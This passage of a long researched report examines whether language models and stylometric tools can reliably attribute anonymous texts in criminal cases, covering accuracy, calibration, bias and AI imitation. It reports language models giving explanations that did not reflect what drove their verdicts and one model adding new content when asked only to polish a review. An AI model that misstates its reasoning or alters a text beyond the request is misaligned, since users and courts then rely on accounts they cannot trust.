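| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% | 10.0% | 52.6% | 3.3% |
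| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% | 5.2% | 52.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 5.3% | 7.4% | 5.1% |

The two confidence columns leave out the ICML reviews and cover the study's public texts: Reddit comments, short stories, research papers and journal reviews.

Opus 5.5 named a paper's reviewer 28% of the time when it saw the review and 2% of the time when it saw only the paper's title and abstract, so the models were not simply guessing who works on a subject. But a review reveals more than style. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. In one correct answer, its stated reasons were that the reviewer claimed to be "primarily a wellbeing researcher", took a specialist's position on a question in economics and used British spelling.

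Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, though each group had only about 30 stories, and better-known authors may have written more of the long ones. In a separate set of 398 private reviews by six people, it named the writer of 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which are much shorter summaries. Two people wrote all the meta-reviews, so length may not be the only reason for that difference either.

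Many criminal texts are shorter than anything in most of these tests. The Reddit comments all had at least 200 words and the shortest story had 181, but most of the texts that Germany's federal police examined had fewer than 200. A text as short as Piper's 125 words can be enough, but only if the model has learned the author's writing well.

### What the results mean for private people

Fable 5.2's accuracy on the Reddit comments depended heavily on how much the user had written before. The table groups its results by how often the user had posted or commented in the same forum during an earlier twelve-month period.

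| Earlier posts and comments | Comments tested | Right username |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

The 2% is a single comment. Results for fiction followed the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the author for 4% of stories by people without a profile on the book site Goodreads, but for every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there.

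To measure exposure more directly, Desai and colleagues gave each model only a person's name or username, asked it twice to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3, and averaged the ratings. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. Opus 5.5 named the author of 1 of the 135 stories by writers it rated below 1.5, and 40 of the 71 stories by writers it rated 1.5 or higher.

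Gemini 4 Argon's ratings predicted Opus 5.5's successes on the stories as well as Opus 5.5's own ratings did, so the ratings probably reflect how much of a person's writing is publicly available, rather than a quirk of the model that gives them. But models may not be equally familiar with all groups of people. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models attribute quotations less accurately for some racial and gender groups than for others, even when the speakers are equally famous.

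Most suspects are private people, so the 55% for ICML reviewers, who are published researchers, is a very poor guide to ordinary cases. The Reddit users with no earlier activity are a closer comparison, but even they had written at least 200 words in forums that the researchers chose for their long posts. If a suspect writes little beyond private messages, a court should expect the model to name the wrong person nearly every time it names anyone.

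Some suspects write so much in public that their anonymity is at risk. For example, Fable 5.2 may be able to recognise a man who has posted 2,000 comments in a programming forum and then sends the forum's moderators an anonymous threat. The police would still have to connect the username to him, and the identification would depend on him writing threats in roughly the way he writes about programming.

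Whether a model recognises somebody also depends on how much reasoning it does before it answers, which providers let users choose. On 19 accounts that Fable 5.2 rated only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest. On unfamiliar accounts, it rose from zero to 8%. Experts who report that a model "does not recognise" somebody should therefore say which setting they used.

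### How much to trust a confident answer

Fable 5.2 tends to be underconfident. On the public texts, its average stated confidence was 17%, but it was right 27% of the time. It stated a confidence of at least 25% in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right about 5% of the time. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, had an expected calibration error of 0.30, meaning its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average. Even if one model's stated confidence is reliable, a court can't assume that another's is.

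Even Fable 5.2's 87% would not hold for private people. The model was wrong about 73% of the public texts, and the published percentages imply that it was at least 25% confident in about one in 22 of those wrong answers. Suppose the police run it on 1,000 anonymous threats, mostly by private people, and it names the right person with at least 25% confidence in ten cases. If it is overconfident as often as in the study, it will also name the wrong person with at least 25% confidence in about 45 of the other 990 cases. Only ten of those 55 or so answers, about 18%, would be right.

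A threshold of 80% would leave only about four wrong names, which is a good argument for a high threshold, but it would probably also exclude some of the ten correct names.

An expert might also run the same prompt several times to see whether the name changes. Desai and colleagues ran theirs five times on each of 1,240 Reddit comments. Overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but the model gave the same answer all five times for only 32.6% of the comments. It mostly switched between wrong names. It was right every time for 25% of the comments and wrong every time for 63%.

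A name that changes from run to run is therefore a warning sign, but a name that stays the same can still be wrong. The model gave the same answer in all five runs for 404 comments, and that answer was right for 310 and wrong for 94 (23%). This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because repeated runs, like Juola's four tests on the Rowling novel, are not independent.

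### Prompts that demand a name

The study's main prompt told models to give their best answer even when unsure. To test how much the wording matters, the researchers also asked Fable 5.2 plainly who wrote the text. They used both prompts on the same 500 journal reviews, a sample in which familiar writers were overrepresented. With the plain question, the model named an author for 294 reviews and was correct for 128 of them. With the main prompt, it named an author for 442 and was correct for 134.

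The demanding prompt produced 148 more names but only six more correct ones. On 500 Reddit comments, it produced 184 more names and 24 more correct ones. The main prompt also asked for detailed evidence, so the demand for a name may not explain the whole difference. Still, an investigator who pushes the model for a name after it has declined to give one will mostly get the names of people who did not write the text.

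Making a model choose from a list of candidates raises accuracy, but it also forces the model to name the wrong person when the true writer isn't listed. For 2,000 of the ICML reviews, Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers and told it to choose from them. Accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. But reviewers could opt out of the public list, and for about 16% of the reviews the true writer wasn't on it.

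The 76% is impressive because the highest possible score for choosing from the list was 84%. When the true reviewer was on the list, the model picked them about nine times in ten. In the other 318 or so cases, the true reviewer was missing and the instructions gave the model no way to be right, so any name it chose was the wrong person's. Those cases account for about two-thirds of all the errors. Police who give a model a list of suspects take the same risk, and should at least let it answer "none of these".

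### Training data that nobody can inspect

If a language model names a suspect from memory, nobody outside the company that built it can establish whether it was trained on the suspect's writing. Researchers can use a tool called Infini-gram to search open collections of training text, but not the collections behind the leading closed models. Desai and colleagues used an open collection as a stand-in and counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference. The counts had a correlation of only 0.31 with how often Fable 5.2 recognised each reviewer.

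The familiarity rating is a better guide on average, but it isn't conclusive in an individual case. Gemini 4 Argon gave 126 correct usernames for Reddit comments, and 70 of them belonged to accounts it had rated below 1.5. The model may have learned from a defendant's writing even if it rates the defendant as unfamiliar.

Asking a model to recite a text doesn't reliably show whether it saw the text in training either. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models given extra training only on Haruki Murakami's books reproduced long passages by other authors, some of them over 400 words. A Gemini model, for example, produced a run of 69 words from Zadie Smith's *White Teeth*, compared with 20 in the baseline. If extra training can bring out text that ordinary prompting does not, a model's failure to recite a suspect's blog is little evidence that it never saw the blog.

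The same secrecy makes it hard to rule out contamination, where the test texts were already in the training data. Desai and colleagues point out that only texts published after a model's release are completely safe from this. Their public texts meet this standard for Opus 5.5 but not quite for Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting them, although its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026. Contamination probably doesn't explain the results, because Opus 5.5 still gave the right username for 17% of the Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2 did best on reviews that had never been public.

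In a criminal case, contamination could be much more damaging. If newspapers print an anonymous threat and name the man the police arrested for it, a model later trained on those articles could name him without using any feature of his writing. Its answer would repeat the accusation while appearing to be independent evidence.

Another problem is that the model may be much better at identifying one candidate than another. Suppose a threatening comment in a forum must be by either Carla, who had posted there more than 500 times, or David, who had never posted there before. Going by the Reddit results, Fable 5.2 would name Carla about 69% of the time if she wrote the comment, but David only about 2% of the time if he did.

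If the model names some third person instead, the evidence favours David as the author, though a detective might think it is neutral or even clears him. The model would fail to name Carla 31% of the time if she were the writer, and it would name neither of them about 98% of the time if David were, assuming that it rarely names Carla by mistake. The likelihood ratio is 98 ÷ 31, or about 3, in favour of David. Nobody can interpret the model's answer correctly without knowing how familiar each candidate is to the model.

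CSAFE's *Algorithmic Evidence in Criminal Trials* describes an unresolved conflict between forensic software developers' intellectual property and defendants' right to question the evidence against them. That debate is mainly about access to source code, which would be of little use here because a language model's code doesn't show which texts it learned from. The defence would need to search the training data. Even then, finding Carla's posts would show only that the model could have learned her style, not that it used this knowledge to name her.

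### New versions and hidden clues

An answer from a language model can also be hard to reproduce. Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 between 9 June and 9 November 2026, so a case that takes a year to reach trial could outlast several versions. If the company has withdrawn the version the police used, neither side can repeat the original test. A newer version is not a substitute because its abilities may differ and its training data may include news reports about the case.

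Newer versions of a model aren't always better at naming authors, either. In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one blogger reported that Opus 4.8 needed four rounds of persuasion before it would guess who wrote one of the blogger's posts, and its first twenty names didn't include the blogger. The older Opus 4.7 named the blogger from the same prompt without any persuasion. But Opus 4.8 had earlier identified the blogger from 500 words of a different post. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why an expert can't assume that one version's error rate applies to the next.

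How an expert accesses the model also affects how often it answers. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when they used the API.

Claude Code can also reveal the author's identity to the model. In an early run, it quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text the account holder had written, so the model may have got the name from the account rather than the writing. The researchers ran their main naming tests through APIs to avoid this. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues explain in *User awareness in frontier models* that Claude Code includes a logged-in user's email address in the text the model receives.

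They also found that the user's identity can change the models' answers to unrelated questions. When the user appeared to be a prominent figure in AI, for instance, Claude stated slightly less confidence that it could solve hard problems. The average effects were small, about one or two percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned the user in only 118 of 14,066 trials, so an expert who reads that reasoning could easily miss the influence.

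In their experiments, the clues to a user's identity included the name of the working folder. A detective who saves an anonymous letter in a folder named after the suspect could give a model the same kind of clue. Unlike the problem of closed training data, this one has a simple solution. The expert can send only the questioned text and the prompt through an API, and keep a complete record for the other side to check.

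### What black-box testing can settle

Supporters can reply that testers can measure a method's error rate without knowing how it works. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, compares such "black-box" studies to software testing, where the tester may know nothing about the code but knows what the result should be. Their best-known success in forensic science is in fingerprint examination, where the FBI and the non-profit Noblis measured the accuracy of examiners' decisions in 2011 without analysing how the examiners reached them. According to the National Institute of Justice's *History and legacy latent fingerprint black box study*, examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of the pairs of prints that came from different people and wrongly excluded 7.5% of those that came from the same person.

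This is a good reply to the claim that secrecy makes the whole technique untestable. The ICML experiment was itself a black-box test. Whatever Fable 5.2's training data contained, the experiment is convincing evidence that the model can recognise many machine-learning researchers from their reviews.

Black-box testing could provide a likelihood ratio in a suitable case. Suppose Fable 5.2 names Carla as the writer of the threatening comment. An expert could run the same version with the same prompt on 300 recent comments by other regular users of the forum and on a set of Carla's recent comments. If it attributes 69% of Carla's comments to her and none of the other users' comments, the true rate of false attributions to her could still be as high as about 1%, so the likelihood ratio would be at least about 69.

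But if Carla is the best-known person in the forum, the model may name her whenever it is unsure. If it wrongly named her for 15 of the 300 comments, the ratio would drop to about 14. The expert would learn this without seeing any of the training data.

Such a test needs texts that the model has not already learned, and it must be run while the same version of the model is still available. The expert must also report every refusal. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-box Studies*, found that ignoring missing answers in a fingerprint study probably made the error rates look too low. Desai and colleagues left refusals out of their accuracy figures. This makes little difference through the API, where the model refused 1% of Reddit comments, but it could matter a great deal through Claude Code, where it gave no answer to 26%.

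Black-box testing is also less reassuring here than it is for fingerprints. A fingerprint examiner's reasoning may be hidden, but another expert can compare the same two prints and disagree. When a language model names someone from memory, the other expert has only the questioned text to examine. A low average error rate can't show whether the model learned the suspect's style, a forum post by someone else under a similar name, or a news report of the arrest.

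The same test could expose a false accusation against a private suspect. If a model never identifies a man as the author of his own letters but names him as the author of the threat, it is probably relying on something other than his writing style.

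## Whom do the systems wrongly name, and how sure do they sound?

When the real writer isn't among the suspects, a program that must choose one of them may give an innocent person a very high percentage, because the percentages only compare the suspects with each other.

Suppose the police suspect that one of five employees wrote an anonymous letter, but none of them did. An analyst scores each employee with Hu and colleagues' next-token method. The scores below are invented.

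| Candidate | Log probability of the letter | Weight | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | −700.0 | 1.000 | 90.1% |
| Farid | −703.0 | 0.050 | 4.5% |
| Grace | −703.5 | 0.030 | 2.7% |
| Hugo | −704.0 | 0.018 | 1.7% |
| Irene | −704.5 | 0.011 | 1.0% |

Each person's weight is e raised to the power of their score minus Emma's, and their percentage is that weight divided by the total, 1.109. Emma gets 90% because the letter is about 20 times more probable after her sample than after Farid's. If every score fell by 100 because the letter fitted all five people far worse, the percentages would stay the same. If the real writer, Jack, joined the list with a score of −690, his weight would be about 22,000 and Emma's share would drop to 0.005%.

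*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* describes the usual remedy, which is to name nobody if the highest score is below a threshold. But raw scores also depend on the length, topic and genre of the questioned text, so one threshold won't suit every case. The paper therefore standardises each candidate's score against the other candidates' scores for the same text.

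That works poorly with a short list of suspects. Emma's score is 1.9 standard deviations above the average of the five, and with five candidates no score can be more than 2 standard deviations above it. A threshold strict enough to clear her would also reject nearly every true writer. The analyst needs scores from many people outside the list, as in the impostors method.

### Who gets the blame when the writer is missing?

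When a program names an innocent person, that person resembles the real writer in gender, age or native language more often than chance would predict. Wyss and Overdorf, in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* (2026), tested this on Reddit users who had stated one of these facts about themselves. They trained a program on about 5,000 words by each of 4, 8 or 16 suspects, then had it assign new comments of at least 128 words to one of those suspects.

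When the true writer was on the list, the program was right about 67% to 89% of the time, and its errors fell no more heavily on one group than another. When the researchers removed the true writer, the program attributed comments more often to people of the writer's own gender. It also tended to choose someone of the writer's own generation, though this was clearer with 16 suspects than with four. The effect for non-native speakers of English was strongest when they all shared a native language.

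A test with the true writer on the list can fail to reveal this bias because the system mostly errs on comments that are untypical of the person who wrote them. When the true writer is not on the list, the system has to attribute even a typical comment to somebody else.

This matters when the police choose suspects for different reasons. Suppose the errors in a threatening letter are typical of Polish speakers, and one of five suspects is Polish. If a sixth person, also Polish, wrote the letter, the program will probably name the Polish suspect by a wide margin. The margin is evidence that the writer speaks Polish, which the police could already see from the letter.

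A language model that names people from memory has no list of candidates, but it may still name someone similar to the real author. SFist reports that when Claude failed to identify the author of a private message, it named two of her close friends, who had published more. That is one anecdote, but Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger test with AI-written texts. They asked models which company's AI had produced each text, and GPT-6.1 Sol answered OpenAI or Anthropic for 93% of texts, although the texts came from eleven companies. If the same is true for human writers, a colleague with a popular blog is the person most at risk of being blamed for a little-known writer's anonymous letter.

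### The Misattribution Unfairness Index

Some people are also at greater risk than others whoever the real writer is. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, measured this for systems that rank a large pool of candidates by the similarity of their embeddings to the questioned text's. Their index is based on how often each person appears among the top k candidates:

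MAUIₖ = Σⱼ max(0, cⱼ − E) ÷ [k × (N_q − E)]

In this formula, cⱼ is the number of times person j appears in the top k, and N_q is the number of searches. E is the number of times each person would appear if the rankings were random. It equals k × N_q divided by the number of candidates, rounded up. The index is 0 if nobody appears more than E times, and 1 if the same k people fill the top k of every ranking.

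For example, in 100 searches among 1,000 candidates with k = 10, E is 1. If ten people each appear in 30 of the top-ten lists and nobody else appears more than once, the index is (10 × 29) ÷ (10 × 99), or 0.29.

The researchers tested five embedding models on collections that included Reddit comments and blogs. The table gives the results for 2,500 searches among 9,000 bloggers, with k = 10 for the index.

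| Model | Right author in the top eight | Index | Bloggers listed over 4 times as often as expected | Most-listed blogger, compared with expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 97% | 0.26 | 189 | 10 times |
| MPNetAR | 96% | 0.23 | 122 | 10 times |
| StyleDistance | 68% | 0.22 | 104 | 7 times |
| SBERT | 61% | 0.36 | 296 | 22 times |
| Wegmann | 45% | 0.14 | 9 | 4 times |

On Reddit, with 111,396 candidates, SBERT listed one person 39 times as often as expected. If the rankings were random, practically nobody would be listed more than four times as often as expected. Accuracy doesn't prevent this unfairness, since LUAR was the best at finding the right author and the second most unfair.

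People whose embeddings lie near the average of all the candidates' embeddings are at the greatest risk of being wrongly named. They write like a typical member of the pool, so their embeddings are fairly close to everyone else's. Among the bloggers, most of the models were also worse at identifying these people when they were the true authors.

A place in the top ten is therefore weaker evidence against bloggers with a higher risk of being wrongly listed. A blogger with an average risk has about a 0.11% chance of appearing there for somebody else's text (10 in 9,000). If LUAR puts the true writer in the top ten 97% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 870. For a blogger with ten times the risk, it is about 87, or lower if LUAR is also less likely to list that blogger for their own texts.

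Alipoormolabashi and colleagues acknowledge that random rankings are an imperfect standard, because a useful system should rank people who write like the author above people who don't. But whatever the fairest average would be, a suspect needs to know their own risk of being wrongly named. The expert can estimate that risk as suggested for Carla, by counting how often the system picks the suspect for texts other people wrote.

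### Is stated confidence any guide?

Neural verification systems can produce likelihood ratios that badly overstate the strength of the evidence, as in the test on 100-word Amazon reviews. Language models differ greatly in how reliable their stated confidence is.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer adds a penalty of 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. Several models with reasonable accuracy still scored worse than a baseline of random guesses with suitably low confidence. The benchmark did not test authorship attribution, so it provides little evidence of how often such models would name the wrong writer.

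Small models' stated confidence can be even less reliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave nearly the maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. This could matter to police forces, which may prefer to run a small model on their own computers rather than send evidence to an outside company.

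*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) describes a test closer to authorship. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, wrote answers by hand to an exam question about happiness. Lee gave the answers to six models and asked them to match each one to an age and gender. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
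| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Five of the six models were not correct more often when they were more confident. Lee used only three texts, and the youngest student's was the most formal, so the table shows how models can fail but not how often. When Fable 5 had to estimate the youngest writer's age without a list of options, its accuracy on that text fell from 92% to 26%.

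The best reply to these results is that the strongest recent models are seldom both confident and wrong when they name authors. This seems to hold even for some obscure writers. Fable 5.2 was confidently wrong in 0.3% of its answers about the public texts that Desai and colleagues used, or about nine answers. Those texts included 281 Reddit comments by people the model rated completely unfamiliar. Even if all nine errors had been about those comments, it would have been confidently wrong on only about 3% of them.

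But everyone in that sample had published something online, so the result doesn't cover people who write only private messages. It also doesn't cover cases where the model must choose from a list of suspects. And it doesn't apply to all leading models, since Gemini 4 Carbon gave confident wrong answers about ten times as often.

### A good explanation can come from a bad method

Using Gemini with web search, Desai and colleagues checked 5,414 factual claims in explanations of who wrote the ICML reviews and found support for 96% of them. That is much better than GPT-4's muddled accounts of two film reviews in 2024. But a true claim, such as that a reviewer uses British spelling, may not have affected which name the model gave.

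Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason affected its verdict by changing that feature of the text and running the model again. Desai and colleagues did this in a related task, deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because it contained a date that predated modern language models. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, hardly any verdicts changed, no more than when they ran the same text twice. The dates were apparently not decisive, but many of the 190 explanations may not have mentioned them, so the test could have missed an effect in a few cases.

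The same change altered 30 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 190 verdicts on who had thought of a text's ideas, whereas only 11 changed when the text stayed the same. The dates probably did influence that model. Readers could not have detected this difference between the two models from their explanations.

Explanations still have some use. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to list its observations before its verdict made it more accurate on some texts. When Fable 5.2 named ICML reviewers, it was more often wrong if its explanation discussed the review's layout and more often right if it discussed earlier research. An expert could use such patterns as a warning, but would still need to change the spelling or remove the references to learn whether those features had produced the name.

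A model can also give a misleading explanation when it acknowledges a mistake. When Lee revealed the students' ages and asked the models to explain their answers, the model with the lowest accuracy and highest confidence in the blind test mentioned its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations.

It is uncertain how much weight jurors would give to a page of reasons from a language model, because the juror experiments described earlier tested numbers and phrases from human experts. In one well-known case, however, investigators heard confident explanations from a human expert in authorship.

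### Donald Foster

Donald Foster, an English professor at Vassar College, became famous for identifying anonymous authors through close reading and computer searches. In 1996 he helped reveal that the journalist Joe Klein had written the anonymous bestseller *Primary Colors*. He had also announced that a funeral elegy from 1612, signed "W.S.", was by Shakespeare. In 2002 another scholar made a better case for the playwright John Ford. Foster conceded, and said he had wrongly dismissed Ford without studying his work closely enough. As with the five employees, the wrong person seemed the best match because the real writer wasn't seriously considered.

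By then Foster had worked on several criminal cases. In 1997 he wrote to Patsy Ramsey, whose daughter JonBenét had been murdered in Colorado, that he knew she was innocent, "absolutely and unequivocally". In March 1998 he told the authorities that only she could have written the ransom note. Prosecutors had already discarded him as a witness, and they never charged her.

Steve Thomas, a detective on the case, wrote in 2000 that Foster had a record of 152 correct attributions and no errors. Such a record means little unless someone has independently confirmed each attribution. Foster still believed then that Shakespeare had written the elegy.

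Foster also advised the FBI on the anthrax letters of 2001. In an October 2003 *Vanity Fair* article, he presented the virologist Steven Hatfill as a possible culprit, comparing Hatfill's travels with the letters' postmarks and analysing his old interviews and unpublished novel about bioterrorism. The FBI later concluded that another government scientist had sent the letters. Hatfill filed a $10 million lawsuit against Foster, Vassar, the magazine's publisher Condé Nast, and *Reader's Digest*, which had printed a shorter version of the article. Condé Nast settled in 2007 for an undisclosed sum.

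The settlement doesn't establish that the article was defamatory, and Foster relied on much more than style. The US attorney general had publicly called Hatfill a "person of interest" before the article appeared, so Foster was not the only source of the damage. But Hatfill never stood trial for the attacks, so he couldn't challenge Foster's methods there, and the settlement came more than three years after the article.

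## What happens when the text was edited, imitated or written by AI?

Authorship analysis assumes that one person chose the words of a text. Mikros warns that this assumption is increasingly unsafe, because people can now have a language model write part of a text, mask their style or copy someone else's. The effect on a finding that two texts share an author depends on what the AI did.

| What the AI did | Who chose the words | Likely effect on the comparison |
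|---|---|---|
| Polished the suspect's own text | The suspect and the AI | The suspect's habits fade, so the analyst may miss a true match. Two people who use the same chatbot may also look like one writer. |
| Imitated the suspect for somebody else | The AI, copying the suspect | The analyst may report a match with an innocent person. |
| Wrote the whole text | The AI | The style doesn't show who asked for the text. |

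### Polished text

When someone asks a chatbot to tidy up an email, the AI replaces some of the writing habits an analyst would look for. Light corrections probably remove few of them. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) tested how well language models could identify a writer's native language from an English essay. The models often still succeeded after an AI had corrected the grammar, because unusual word choices remained, but heavier rewriting cut accuracy from 88.9% to 28.7%.

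AI rewriting also makes individual writers harder to identify. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise their style, then asked two models to name the authors. On the private reviews by six people, accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. The rewriting worked less well for authors the models could already recognise easily, perhaps because their stories kept the same plots and themes. Opus 5.5 named the writers of 32 out of 34 stories by such authors before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

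AI drafts can also make different people's writing look alike. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until they sounded like their own writing. The researchers compared the results using LUAR, one of the neural systems described earlier. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but they were still closer to AI text, and to other people's edited drafts, than to that person's unaided writing. The participants felt that the edited drafts represented their style.

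An attribution test could produce a false match if the suspect and the real writer of a threat both drafted their texts with the same chatbot. The risk is greater if the test uses old texts to judge how rare a phrase is. The Enron emails, for example, long predate chatbots, so a phrase that thousands of chatbot users now share could look rare in a test based on them. Recent texts by other users of the same chatbot would make a better comparison. An expert can use the suspect's writing from before they started using AI, but it may be years older than the questioned text, and people's writing changes.

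Polishing can also change what a text says. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives an example of a model adding new information to a peer review when asked only to polish it. In a criminal case, a letter could match the suspect's writing even though the AI added its one threatening sentence. Timothy Evans's statements raised a similar problem, since a police officer may have worded the parts that incriminated him.

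### Can AI imitate a particular person?

Jamie Starbuck imitated his wife's emails without AI, and he put the semicolons in the wrong places. Zeng and Nini tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o would do better. They gave it samples of a real person's company emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite somebody else's text in that person's style. They used four kinds of prompt, from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model compared several plans and drafts. Six verification methods then compared each imitation with the real person's writing.

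Most of the likelihood ratios correctly favored the conclusion that the imitated person had not written the text. The elaborate prompts did not consistently produce better imitations than the simple one. The methods rejected imitated tweets most strongly and imitated emails least strongly. STAR gave the strongest evidence against the imitations, while AdHominem's results were often close to inconclusive. LambdaG and the impostors method rejected imitations slightly less often than they rejected real texts by other people.

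LUAR and STAR, by contrast, rejected imitations more often than real texts by other people. On the emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for GPT-4o's imitations than for the real texts, and n-gram tracing's was 40% higher. These relative increases imply that both methods did badly on the real texts. Even if LUAR rejected every imitation, it can have rejected at most about 59% of the real texts (100 ÷ 1.69), so its false positive rate on them was at least about 41%. The same calculation gives at least 28% for n-gram tracing.

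### The role of lexical diversity

Zeng and Nini's explanation is that GPT-4o varied its wording too much. They measured this in three ways. The type–token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use over different words:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each different word's share of the text. A text of four different words has an entropy of 2 bits, while "very very very good" has 0.81 bits. The last measure was the size of the text after compression, because repetitive text shrinks more.

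The imitations scored higher than the target's real writing on all three measures in emails, text messages and tweets. N-gram tracing can detect a phrase that a person repeats, such as "to be honest" in every other message. If the imitation keeps changing the phrase, it shares fewer sequences with the person's real writing and its n-gram tracing score falls.

Other research supports this for text that AI writes from scratch. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human writing with the output of eight models in five kinds of text. On average, the AI text was one standard deviation higher in entropy and two higher in lexical diversity. But when AI edited human texts, lexical diversity rose only slightly and entropy fell.

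That makes Zeng and Nini's result a little puzzling, because their imitations were also rewritten human texts. They used a single source text for each collection, so some of the extra variety may have come from the three people who wrote those sources. Newer models' texts may also be harder to distinguish from human writing. Shan and colleagues' classifier, which used 14 simple measurements, separated most models' texts from human writing with over 90% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 79% for gpt-oss-120b.

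A rejection based on signs of machine writing also doesn't clear the suspect of sending the text. It suggests that the suspect didn't choose the words, but the suspect may have asked an AI to write them.

### Imitations that succeeded

Zeng and Nini used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and tested only imitation by prompting. They did not try specially trained models or an imitator who kept refining the text. They also did not test whether an imitation that the software rejects might still fool human readers.

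Some imitations have passed other tests. Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, had five open models imitate the writers of academic essays, then tested the results with their own verification program. When the models were given two paragraphs by the writer, the program accepted 91% to 100% of the imitations as the writer's own. When they were given only a statistical summary of the writer's style, it accepted 3% to 7%.

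The judging model may have accepted imitations too easily. Its same-author pairs were the beginning and end of one essay, so its 97.5% accuracy doesn't show that it could match two separate essays by one person. It may have relied partly on subject matter, though that may not explain the whole result, because the prompts told the imitating models to write about a different topic from the sample paragraphs.

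The imitations that Jemama and Kumar collected were still unusually predictable. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts each word from the words before it, and the imitations averaged about 16, compared with 29.5 for the human essays. This is compatible with the high entropy that Zeng and Nini found, because entropy depends on how varied the words are, and a text can use many different words in a very predictable order.

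Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, can sometimes imitate people without being shown samples of their writing. Desai and colleagues gave it the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, had it write two comments in the style of each, and then asked it who had written them. For 166 of the accounts, the model had both answered that it knew the user and identified the user from real comments. It named the target from at least one imitation for 74 of those 166 users (45%), but for only 14 of the other 399 (4%). People who write a lot in public are therefore easier to imitate as well as to recognise.

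But Opus 5.5 both wrote the imitations and judged them, so it may have been recognising its own version of each user's style. The test shows that a 2026 model can write imitations good enough to mislead itself, but not whether they would mislead LambdaG.

Even a small chance of imitation can greatly weaken a match. Suppose a system matches 80% of true writers and wrongly matches 2% of ordinary texts by other people, so that a match has a likelihood ratio of 40. Suppose it also matches half of all AI imitations to the person imitated, and that if the suspect is innocent, there is a 10% chance that the real writer used AI to imitate them. The probability of a false match is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, and the ratio falls to about 12. Even if the system never wrongly matched an ordinary text, the ratio would rise only to 16 (80 ÷ 5).

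The linguist can't supply the 10% in this example, because it depends on who had a motive to frame the suspect and access to the suspect's writing, or on whether the suspect has written enough online for a model to imitate their style.

### Did a person write the text?

Before comparing a questioned text with anyone's writing, an analyst should ask whether a person wrote it. The best detectors now very rarely mistake human writing for AI. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on text by people and by four language models. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Becker Friedman Institute, 2025) reports that Pangram, one of the commercial products, almost never flagged human writing or missed AI writing in medium-length and long passages. Chicago Booth reports that all three commercial products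 wrongly flagged under 1% of human texts, but that Originality.ai missed 10% to 40% of AI texts, depending on the model that wrote them. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions choose a false positive rate they can tolerate, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors at that rate.

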